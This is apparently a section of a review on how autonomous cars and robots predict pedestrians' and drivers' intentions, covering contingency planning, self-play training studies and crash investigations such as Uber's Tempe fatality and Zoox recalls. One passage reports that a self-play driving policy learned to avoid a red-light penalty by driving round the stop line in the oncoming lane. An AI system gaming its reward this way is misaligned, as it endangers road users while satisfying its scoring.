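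This study can't show what a very accurate network would achieve, because its network predicted less accurately than a constant-velocity model. The network's average error was 1.20 metres in Michigan and 1.09 metres in Toulouse, compared with 1.15 and 0.93 metres for constant velocity. The robot that ignored everyone reached the most goals, presumably because people got out of its way. People can put up with this from a robot moving at 0.3 m/s, but not from a car. When the robot took people into account, they did less than it did to avoid collisions. In Michigan, where the robot was smaller, people's movements on average made a collision slightly more likely.

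Some forecast is often better than none. In a simulation from *Multi-Transmotion* (2024), adding a learned predictor to a robot's navigation cut its collision rate from 1.93% to 0.39%. But without the predictor the robot had no forecast, so a simple forecast that assumes constant velocity might have achieved much of the same improvement.

### Keeping more than one plan

A planner may gain little from a detailed forecast if it uses only the most likely path. Suppose a network predicts a 70% chance that a woman at the kerb will stay there and a 30% chance that she will cross. This planner ignores the possible crossing and keeps its speed. If the chance of crossing rises to 51%, it suddenly plans for a crossing and brakes hard.

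Contingency planning keeps a plan for each possibility. One plan continues past the woman and the other stops for her, but both must begin in the same way because it isn't yet clear which the car will need. If the car is 30 metres away at 50 km/h and keeps its speed for one second, it will be 16 metres from her and need 21 to stop. If it instead brakes gently, at 2 m/s², during that second, it will be 17 metres away and need only 16, so it can still follow either plan once her movement is clear.

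*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) explains that the length of this shared beginning matters because a car that commits too early may choose the wrong plan, while one that waits too long may miss a gap in traffic. A review, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says such planners are still difficult to run in real time in dense traffic, where several road users could each act in several ways.

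Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, compared a contingency planner of this kind with one that used only the most likely forecast. They selected 50 recorded 15-second scenes, including merges, lane changes and pedestrian crossings, in which the car and another road user would reach the same point at nearly the same time. They ran each planner through the scenes in simulation with several predictors. The "perfect" predictor used the other road users' actual next movements from the recording. The kinematic predictor projected their present movement forward, either at constant velocity or with six variations in turning and acceleration.

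The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, comfort and safety margins. A collision that is the car's fault reduces the score for that scene to zero.

| Predictor | Collisions, single forecast | Score, single forecast | Collisions, contingency plans | Score, contingency plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12% | 0.75 | 2% | 0.88 |
| MTR | 12% | 0.70 | 8% | 0.82 |
| MTR-Mini | 16% | 0.70 | 2% | 0.85 |
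| Wayformer | 14% | 0.65 | 6% | 0.84 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 10% | 0.69 | 4% | 0.84 |
| Autobot | 14% | 0.59 | 8% | 0.79 |
| Autobot-Mini | 14% | 0.58 | 4% | 0.81 |
| Kinematic | 18% | 0.70 | 4% | 0.75 |

Learned prediction barely helped the single-forecast planner. The planner had slightly fewer collisions when it used the networks than when it used the kinematic predictor, but none of the networks gave it a higher overall score. Even with perfect forecasts it still had six collisions in 50 scenes, so better prediction could not make up for the planner's other limitations.

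The contingency planner scored higher with every network than with the kinematic predictor. Much of the difference is probably because the car drove a little faster and more smoothly with the networks. The car had two collisions with the kinematic predictor and between one and four with the networks, so fewer collisions do not explain the higher scores.

These collision rates are very uncertain, because a single collision changes a rate by two percentage points. Two collisions in 50 scenes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The reduction in collisions from changing the planner is more convincing, because it occurred whichever predictor was used. But the contingency planner also drove about 6 to 16% slower, so some of the reduction may have come from lower speed.

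The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. A pedestrian who would have waited for a faster car still walked out in front of it, and a driver who would have made room did not. The fixed paths made perfect forecasts possible and kept the comparison between predictors fair, but they also removed the reactions that make prediction difficult in traffic.

The most accurate network did not always produce the best driving. MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, made slightly larger prediction errors but scored higher with the contingency planner. With the single-forecast planner, the stability of the forecasts also affected driving. Autobot's forecasts changed most from moment to moment, so the car kept switching plans and drove jerkily.

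### From recordings to driving

Comparing a machine's forecasts with recordings is called open-loop testing, because the machine never acts on the forecasts. In closed-loop testing, it does act on them, and researchers score what happens. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a machine in a closed loop must handle situations its own earlier decisions created, while a recording always returns it to the human driver's path.

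*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors with two planners in a simulator where other road users react to the car. It scored the driving on speed, smoothness and how often the car came within a metre of anyone. A predictor's error on recorded data did not reliably indicate how well the car would score, but its error measured while the car was driving did. If a forecast makes the car brake, the people around it behave differently from those in the recording, and the predictor then has to forecast their new behaviour.

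A forecast can also arrive too late to be useful. When the more sophisticated planner had to work in real time, it achieved a driving score of 0.75 with constant-velocity forecasts but only 0.62 to 0.65 with neural networks. When Tran and colleagues slowed the simulation by a factor of 30, it scored 0.76 with constant velocity and 0.73 to 0.77 with the networks. Faster computers would shrink the networks' disadvantage, but their extra accuracy brought little benefit even when they had plenty of time.

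The best evidence that better prediction and better driving go together comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained networks of increasing size on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. Each network learned to forecast how up to eight road users would move together. After brief further training, it planned the car's own path in a simulator where some of the other road users could react. Both the prediction errors and the number of failed scenes fell as training computing power increased.

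Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this relationship because they compared networks with different designs and training methods. Their own study changed only the scale, so it is a better controlled test. However, a scene also counted as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver, and the paper does not report collisions separately. The same network learned to forecast and to plan, so it may have driven better because it had learned more about driving in general. The result therefore doesn't show that giving a separate planner better forecasts of pedestrians would prevent crashes.

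Other researchers have looked for open-loop scores that predict driving performance better than displacement error does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that a newer score, which includes collisions and progress, ranked eight driving systems in nearly the same order as closed-loop tests. This is a small sample, and the score evaluates the car's own planned path, so it can't be used for forecasts of where pedestrians will go.

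Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, proposed a score for forecasts in December 2025. It gives more weight to accuracy in simple scenes and to variety in dangerous ones, where a planner needs to know about several things a person might do:

score = P(critical) × variety + (1 - P(critical)) × accuracy

A neural network estimates P(critical), the probability that a scene is dangerous. Variety is the area over which the predicted positions spread, and accuracy is the negative of the displacement error.

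Da and colleagues tested the score on 9,059 recorded scenes with one planner and three learned predictors. Its correlation with driving performance was between 0.18 and 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Accuracy alone had a correlation of between -0.34 and -0.40, so the car tended to drive worse in scenes with lower prediction error. Some kinds of scene may be easy to predict but hard to drive through, so this doesn't mean accurate forecasts cause bad driving.

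The new score is an improvement, but even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in driving performance. The score also rewards varied predictions whether or not they are plausible. A network could raise its score in a dangerous scene by predicting movements all over the street, and a planner that treated them all as likely might never move the car.

### What follows for intention models

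None of these studies compared two predictors that differed only in whether they had a variable for a person's intention. MTR comes closest to having one, because its design includes a step that its developers call "intention localization". With the contingency planner, MTR scored 0.82 and Wayformer scored 0.84. The two networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the value of that step.

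The studies do mean that intention models need stronger evidence. Even if an estimate of intention or attention lowers displacement error, it may not make a machine safer. In the virtual-reality study of gaze, for example, the best combination of information improved two-second forecasts by about two centimetres, which is too little to change the path most planners would choose.

Intention models may still be useful. If they mainly help by anticipating the rare pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly, they will barely reduce average error, and 50 scenes may not include a single case. An intention model might also help a planner decide which possibilities to prepare for. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) describes a planner that considers several hypotheses about what each person wants, such as whether a cyclist wants to keep crossing or turn back. Letting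 the planner expect different people to reveal their intentions at different times raised its success rate from 66% to 94%. Both versions used hypotheses about intentions, so the improvement came from the change in timing.

A planner can also prepare for several possibilities without representing intentions explicitly, as the contingency planner in Bouzidi and colleagues' study did with predicted paths. The emergency manoeuvre in a safety envelope is a contingency plan for anything the woman might do within the assumed limits, but preparing for all of that slows the car somewhat. An intention model would be worth adding if it let the car regain some of that speed without causing more collisions.

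## Experiments comparing machines with and without a model of the person

An obvious test is to build the same machine with and without a model of the person and compare how the two versions drive. Swamy and colleagues came closest to this in 2019, when they compared an explicit model of a person's aims with networks that had no such model. They used a simulated robot car and a simulated human driver, and did not include pedestrians.

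### Merging in front of another driver

The robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two lorries ahead block the middle and right lanes, so it has to move left. A human driver is coming up behind, in the left or middle lane. The robot does best if it pulls into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If it predicts that the human will not slow down, it waits, merges behind and makes less progress.

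Swamy and colleagues designed the task so that this expectation would matter. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind another car and tried to get it to move aside. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan, so the task was of little use for distinguishing good models from bad ones.

The "human" is a program that looks five steps ahead and picks the plan that scores best on five things: distance from the other car, position in the lane, forward progress, gentle control, and staying on the road. It also receives the robot's plan in advance. The first experiment therefore tests the goal-based model under ideal conditions, because that model assumes exactly this behaviour and only has to learn how heavily the human weighs each of the five.

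Before the test, the goal-based model and the black-box predictors all learned from recordings of the human driving alone. They then received further data, which differed between the three black-box versions.

| Method | Further data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based model | The human's responses to a car driving nearby at constant velocity | Merged in front from the start, and improved with data |
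| Black box | The same | Kept merging behind |
| Black box | The robot's own drives, with retraining after each round | Kept merging behind |
| Black box with idealised exploration | The robot's own drives, plus drives by a robot that already knew how the human would respond | Matched the goal-based model with about ten times the data |
| Model-free learning | The robot's own trial and error | Never matched it, even with several orders of magnitude more data |

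The goal-based model was built on the assumption that people try not to hit other cars, so it predicted that the human would slow down for a merging robot even with no examples of the human reacting to anyone. The black-box network was trained only on data from a lone driver, so its predictions hardly changed with the robot's plan.

Letting the black-box robot collect its own data didn't fix this. It predicted that the human would drive on, so it never tried to merge in front, and its data never included a human making room. Idealised exploration supplied those missing examples. Swamy and colleagues write that this version matched the goal-based model's performance, although they also write, in the caption to the results, that on average it still let the human pass first.

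A real development team has no robot that can already predict how people will respond. It may, however, have recordings of people merging in front of one another, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that these could serve the same purpose. A company with a large fleet has many such recordings, so the failure of the first two black-box versions is only weak evidence that a black-box approach would fail for that company. It is stronger evidence for situations that even a large fleet has rarely recorded.

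The poor result for model-free learning is also hard to interpret. That robot had no model of the human, but it had no model of how its own car moved either, and it couldn't plan ahead. Any of these limitations could explain its poor performance.

### When the simulated human breaks the rules

Swamy and colleagues then altered the human in eight ways that the goal-based model did not allow for. One version reacted only to cars inside its field of view. Another planned one step ahead instead of five. Others had weaker control of the car, panicked when another car came close behind, or swerved away as soon as the robot turned slightly towards their lane. An aggressive version tried to stay in front of the robot instead of keeping away from it.

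The goal-based model again did better when data were scarce. The black-box predictors eventually matched it in most cases but, oddly, did not outperform it, even though its assumptions were now wrong.

The aggressive human shows how this happened. The goal-based model predicted that this driver would slow down more than it did. The robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead, and the false prediction led it to merge in front. With a correct prediction, it would not have merged. But merging in front earned more reward over the whole drive, so the error happened to make up for the planner's short horizon.

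This result does not show that the goal-based robot was safer, because Swamy and colleagues measured total reward, which combines progress with keeping clear of other cars. A robot that pulls out in front of an aggressive driver because it wrongly expects that driver to brake may score well and still be unsafe on a motorway.

In a final test, models trained on the original human drove among the altered ones without retraining. The goal-based model generally did better here too, especially with humans who drove more slowly than the original. It correctly kept predicting that they would make room. The black-box network predicted poorly once the human's behaviour differed from its training data. This supports the claim that assumptions about goals help a machine in unfamiliar situations, though the researchers also chose what counted as unfamiliar.

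Swamy and colleagues expect black-box predictors to do better in general, given enough data of the right kind. They warn that in another task, wrong predictions might combine with a short-sighted planner to produce bad results rather than good ones. They add that the goal-based model would have looked no better than the failed black-box versions if it had started differently and its data had contained no examples of one car influencing another. The black-box network was also tiny, with three layers of 128 units.

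The experiment is good evidence that correct assumptions about people can replace a lot of data, but it doesn't show how much those assumptions would help a team that already has the data.

### Practising against copies

Simulators have since become fast enough to supply more experience than Swamy and colleagues could have used. In self-play, copies of one driving policy (a network that turns what a car observes into its next action) practise together on simulated roads. Each copy learns by trial and error, and the other copies around it improve at the same time. This method needs no human driving data, and the policy contains no separate model of anyone's aims.

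*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest early example, built at Apple. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds with up to 150 road users in each. Together they travelled 1.6 billion km in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Every road user had places to reach and lost points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh driving.

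Each copy could observe the position, size, heading and speed of those nearby, but not their goals. The researchers also varied the weight each copy gave to collisions and traffic rules, and hid these weights from the others. Up to 5% of copies occasionally failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked for no reason. The other copies could not identify these ones beforehand, so they had to learn to drive safely around all of them.

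The policy beat the best specialised systems on three public benchmarks without training on any of them. In one, based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers themselves judged that only five of these were both avoidable and the policy's fault. The surrounding cars there followed the paths of recorded human drivers, but a simple rule controlled their speed.

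Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report more than 3 million km between incidents in long simulated drives, and cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers as a comparison. The two figures measure different things. In the simulation, the policy shared the road with copies of itself, all set to put safety first, and it received exact positions instead of finding objects with cameras.

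Gigaflow's policy also has no memory, so it can't distinguish a pedestrian who has just stopped at the kerb from one who has stood there for a minute. Nor can it infer a goal from a series of steps, as inverse planning does. Its results are therefore strong evidence that a car can handle simulated traffic without using drivers' past behaviour to infer what each of them wants.

These results are weak evidence about pedestrians. Gigaflow simulated pedestrians as small agents that moved by the same equations as its cars. In one of the other benchmarks, a fifth of the policy's recorded violations occurred when pedestrians or cyclists darted into the road without reacting to the car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the benchmark and say that preventing such collisions would require tailoring the policy to that scenario. But a child who runs out from between parked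 cars may not react either, and a car can reduce that danger by slowing down.

### Relying on others to give way

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar approach, aiming to put the result on a real car. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city. Each was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had much less training.

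On three sets of tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, their two policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with between 92 and 99 for Gigaflow. The policy they studied most closely hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's, but it sometimes took the wrong turning, often ignored stop signs and lost points at traffic lights. In some cases it had learned to avoid the penalty for crossing a red light by driving round the stop line in the oncoming lane.

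To test giving way, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. Copies of the policy drove both cars. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the researchers hid the yield lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

So the copies had found a way to avoid each other that had little to do with the rules people follow. A human on the main road expects the other car to wait. If the self-driving car pulls out because its copies would have let it in, the coordination it learned in training becomes dangerous. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate as one of the policies' main faults.

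Pedestrians in the training world crossed the road on precomputed paths, whatever the cars did. Sisask and colleagues used 64 crosswalk scenes to test what the policy had learned from this.

| Pedestrian | What the car did | Share of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to cross | Stopped | 39% |
| Already crossing | Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
| Already crossing | Drove over the crosswalk behind the pedestrian | 71% |
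| Already crossing | Drove over the crosswalk in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

Sisask and colleagues count the two middle rows together as yielding, which gives 85%. But passing behind a pedestrian is safe only if she keeps walking. No pedestrian in training had ever stopped or turned back because of a car, so nothing in training taught the policy to allow for this. It had learned to steer around moving objects rather than to give way to people.

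One proposed remedy is to penalise a car for passing someone who is waiting to cross. This is easy in a simulator, because the programmer decides who is waiting and who is just standing there. The finished car might have no variable for intention, but the penalty used to train it would depend on one.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Self-play works in chess because a program that beats strong copies of itself can usually beat people too. Driving also depends on conventions, such as who goes first, and several conventions may work equally well among copies. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call the results of self-play "effective but alien". A car rewarded only for arriving safely might drive on the wrong side of the road if all its copies do too.

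Their remedy starts with a small network that imitates 30 minutes of recorded human driving. On its own, this network drives badly. The researchers then train a second policy by self-play and penalise it for departing from the first:

loss = self-play loss + 0.075 × average of Σ h(a) × log(h(a) / p(a))

Here h(a) is the probability that the imitating network gives to action a, and p(a) is the probability that the new policy gives it. The sum is zero when the two agree. If the imitating network brakes with probability 0.8 and carries on with probability 0.2, the sum is 0.19 for a policy that gives each action 0.5, and 1.36 for one that brakes with probability 0.1. The policy can still depart from human habits where the reward for arriving safely is large enough.

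Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 scenes among recorded road users. They compared them with SMART, a network that learns by imitation.

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
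| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. The remaining collisions were also milder. With self-play alone, 23% of at-fault collisions changed a car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% for the best policy that used human data. However, the policies that used human data left the road more often.

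Part of the improvement may come from driving more slowly. The policy with human data took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the policy without it. A fair test of shared conventions would compare policies that travel equally fast. The recorded road users also couldn't react to the car. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

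The 30 minutes of data came entirely from people driving Waymo's cars, so they contain no examples of how people walk. Earlier, *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used far more human data, guiding self-play with a large model trained on Waymo's full dataset. This made simulated traffic more realistic, but pedestrians in the main experiments only replayed recorded paths.

The Tartu yielding tests show the problem of alien conventions directly, so they are better evidence of it than the scores in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. In that paper, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) conclude that policies trained purely by self-play overfit to their training partners. In difficult scenes, one such policy scored 60 out of 100 among copies of itself and 39 among recorded drivers. But a rule-based planner that had never trained with anyone fell by nearly the same proportion in the same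 comparison, from 29 to 21. Much of the self-play policy's drop may therefore come from the recorded drivers' inability to react.

Practising among copies may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) reports no consistent advantage over training a single car among other simulated traffic.

### Structure, human data or practice

These experiments differ in where the machine gets its knowledge of people. The goal-based model gets much of it from its designers, who decide what people care about. Imitation gets it from recordings. Self-play replaces both with practice, but someone still has to decide how the simulated people behave.

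In the simulator used in *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), pedestrians and cyclists learn by trial and error, as the cars do, each with their own way of moving and their own rewards. Pedestrians lose points for straying into the road, which lets them learn to wait at the kerb and sometimes to jaywalk. A car policy trained among them scored 67.5 on 80 difficult scenes, many with pedestrians or cyclists, while one trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. On a broader set of 335 scenes the difference was smaller, at 70.1 against 66.7.

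The car in SHRED has no named variable for a pedestrian's aims, but the rewards its designers gave the pedestrians in its training world are assumptions about what people want, much like the five features in the merging task. If real pedestrians care about something these rewards leave out, the car may be just as unprepared as one with an incomplete list of goals.

| Work | Assumptions about people | Human driving data | Pedestrians in training |
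|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues, goal-based | In the car's model | None, the human is simulated | None |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | In the simulator | None | Small agents that move like cars |
| Sisask and colleagues | In the simulator | None | Fixed paths |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Few beyond avoiding collisions | 30 minutes or more | Copies of the policy |
| Chang and colleagues, SHRED | In the simulator | None | Learn with their own rewards |

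Assumptions about people's goals and data about their behaviour also provide different information. If two drivers reach a junction together and both want to cross, knowing their goals isn't enough to predict who will go first. This problem didn't arise in the merging task because the simulated human knew the robot's plan. On a real street, people settle it by convention, which varies from place to place. A small amount of local data may help a car predict who will go first better than a detailed model of each driver's goals would. The data would help less with rare events, which almost certainly won't occur in 30 minutes of ordinary driving.

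### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a car on a real road or among real pedestrians. The simulated pedestrians followed scripts, replayed recordings or pursued rewards that a programmer had chosen, and the simulations included no pedestrians reading phones. Most of the policies received a list of objects instead of images, so they couldn't detect which way anyone was looking. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to simulated camera views, but a network can learn about people's attention from those views only if the simulated people look around as real people do.

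No one has isolated the effect of an explicit model of human intentions. The goal-based model in the merging task differed from the models it was compared with in its assumptions, its way of predicting and how much data it needed. A cleaner experiment would give two cars the same sensors, training data and planner, and add an estimate of people's intentions or attention to only one of them. If that car hit fewer people at the same average speed, or drove faster without hitting more, the improvement could be attributed to the estimate.

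Such a trial would be difficult to run. If one version hit 1% of the people who stepped out in front of it and the other hit 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could not use volunteers at 50 km/h, and moving dummies on a test track have no intentions to infer, so the dummies would have to copy the movements and glances of real pedestrians. A small robot moving at walking pace could face real people who had not noticed it, and researchers could count near misses instead of collisions. This would test whether modelling attention helps, but only at speeds where simply stopping already works well.

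## What goes wrong when an inferred intention is wrong or overconfident

Nobody has run such a trial, but companies have tested cars with prediction software on public roads for more than a decade, and official documents record some of the mistakes. These documents show how a wrong estimate of intention can lead to a crash, and what engineers changed afterwards. Nobody files a report when a car correctly slows down for someone, so the documents can't show how often such estimates prevent collisions.

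### Misjudging the woman at the kerb

An inverse-planning model can only assign probability to the goals on its list. Suppose an engineer setting up the kerb scene replaces crossing with reading a timetable at the kerb, keeping the same prior of 0.3 and the same Q values. After the woman takes two steps towards the kerb, the model gives the timetable a probability of 0.82 and predicts that she will stop there. The result doesn't show that the list is incomplete. Omitting crossing is equivalent to giving it a prior of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, its probability stays at zero whatever she does.

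Even if the list is complete, the model may overestimate how rational she is. If her first step is along the pavement, the probability that she is crossing falls from 0.3 to about 0.065 with β = 1. With β = 3, someone who wanted to cross would take that step only about once in 400 times, so the probability falls to about 0.001. A car that slows whenever the chance of crossing exceeds 1% would therefore slow with β = 1 but not with β = 3.

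The gap grows if she takes a second step along the pavement, perhaps to see past a parked van, and then turns and walks into the road.

| What she has done so far | Chance of crossing, β = 1 | Chance of crossing, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One step along the pavement | 0.065 | 0.001 |
| Two steps along the pavement | 0.011 | 0.000003 |
| Then one step towards the road | 0.036 | 0.00006 |
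| Then a second | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Then a third | 0.29 | 0.026 |

With β = 1, the estimate never drops below 1%. With β = 3, it drops to three in a million and doesn't climb back above 1% until she has taken three steps towards the road. By then she is in the road, because she started one step from the kerb.

A high β gives a clearer warning about people who act efficiently, but the estimate recovers slowly when they don't. If the pedestrian had walked straight towards the kerb, one step would have raised the probability of crossing to 0.90 with β = 3, compared with 0.58 with β = 1. One way to speed up the recovery is to let the goal change. If the model allowed a 1% chance before each step that she decides to cross after all, the estimate would stay at about 0.01 however far she had walked along the pavement, and a single step towards the road would raise it to about 0.18.

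A network trained on recordings can produce probabilities that are just as extreme. If nearly everyone who walked along the pavement in the recordings carried on, the network will give a very low probability to the next person turning. This may be right on average but wrong for a child whose friend has just called from across the road. The average can also be wrong when the streets change. Gesnouin and colleagues found that a correction to a network's probabilities did not carry over to other footage.

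Even if a car correctly infers what the woman wants, it can still be wrong about how she will respond to the car, for instance if it expects her to wait but she hasn't seen it.

### The death in Tempe

The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds before the impact.

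The system classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal for that class and the object's earlier positions. It could assign a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might still predict a crossing from their speed. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions in its next prediction.

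| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
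| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

At 44.6 mph, a car needs about 38 metres to stop on the assumptions used earlier, a distance it covers in 1.9 seconds at that speed. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have left room to stop. But the system had just classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, out of the SUV's way.

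The first mistake was in perception, since the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its assumptions about goals then made the mistake worse. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software predicted that she would move along it because vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually do. Constant-velocity prediction, which uses no goal, would probably have done better if it had kept track of her past positions. Even if the system had recognised her as a pedestrian, it would have had no explicit goal to assign to someone crossing there.

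The software then delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

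The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB judged her distraction the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. The missing goal was therefore only one of several faults that led to the pedestrian's death, and an attentive operator would probably have made up for all of them.

A much simpler system might also have prevented the collision. The Volvo had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations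 assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed, so the braking might have avoided fewer collisions in reality. Even so, they are good evidence for a separate braking system that reacts to a collision course without first inferring where a person wants to go.

Uber changed most of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. The company removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on how fast braking could change to 20 m/s³, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

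The simulation doesn't show how much the new goal contributed, because the software also recognised her correctly and remembered her movements. The software's engineers had also already studied the crash used in the simulation. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. That speed limit alone cut the stopping distance by about 60%, whatever the software predicted.

### Drivers who did not do as predicted

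In a recall report to the regulator, NHTSA, the robotaxi company Zoox comes close to describing an error about intention (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025). Zoox says that its cars could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a vehicle edging out of a driveway. The software predicted that the vehicle would pull into the robotaxi's lane, when it was about to stop.

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas hit a car after misjudging what the other driver would do. According to Claims Journal (2025), Zoox said the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it anticipated that the other car would keep moving. That would have made sense if the car had kept moving, but its driver stopped to let the robotaxi pass, so the robotaxi was steering towards a stationary car. It braked hard but still hit the car. Nobody was hurt.

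A driver creeping out of a driveway may have decided to go or may only be trying to see past a hedge. The car's movement can look the same in both cases until it stops or pulls out, so the mistake was about something like intention. But the recall report describes a wrong prediction of the other vehicle's trajectory, without specifying whether Zoox's software had a separate variable for the driver's decision. An end-to-end network or an ordinary trajectory predictor could make the same error.

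The confidence of the prediction mattered as well as its content. Predicting that the other car would probably pull out need not cause a crash if the planner also prepares for it to stop, as a contingency planner does. Zoox found that the fault arose only above 40 mph. On the earlier assumptions, a car at 40 mph needs about 32 metres to stop, more than twice the distance at 25 mph, so it has to commit to a course of action before the other driver's choice is clear.

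Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, before it had confirmed the cause, it let its cars resume driving only on routes with speeds below 40 mph. It confirmed the cause the next day and had updated the software in all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April. The update lets the cars go faster again, but the recall report doesn't describe how it changed the predictions, so outsiders can't judge whether it would help with a driver who behaves oddly in some other way.

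A self-driving car can crash when it wrongly expects another driver to make room. On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car in Silicon Valley pulled out to get round some sandbags and hit a city bus. According to the Associated Press (2016), Google said the car had predicted that the bus would yield. The car's test driver expected the same. Waymo (2016), the company that Google's project became, later suggested that the bus driver had probably assumed the car would stay where it was.

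The planner of Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues relied on the same kind of response when it merged in front of a driver it predicted would slow down. In the crash, a human made the same prediction as the software, so imitating human judgement better would not necessarily have prevented it. Waymo changed the software to account for buses and other large vehicles being less likely to yield. This makes the average forecast more accurate, but the software still can't be sure what a particular bus driver will do. A car that edges out doesn't have to predict this correctly if it keeps enough room to stop.

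### When caution causes the collision

An earlier Zoox recall concerned cars that braked too readily. On 24 April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. A motorcyclist accelerating behind it, apparently to overtake, hit the back of the car. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and moved from its left side to its right. According to the chronology published by NHTSA, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked hard. The braking helped to cause a collision when the motorcyclist ran into the car.

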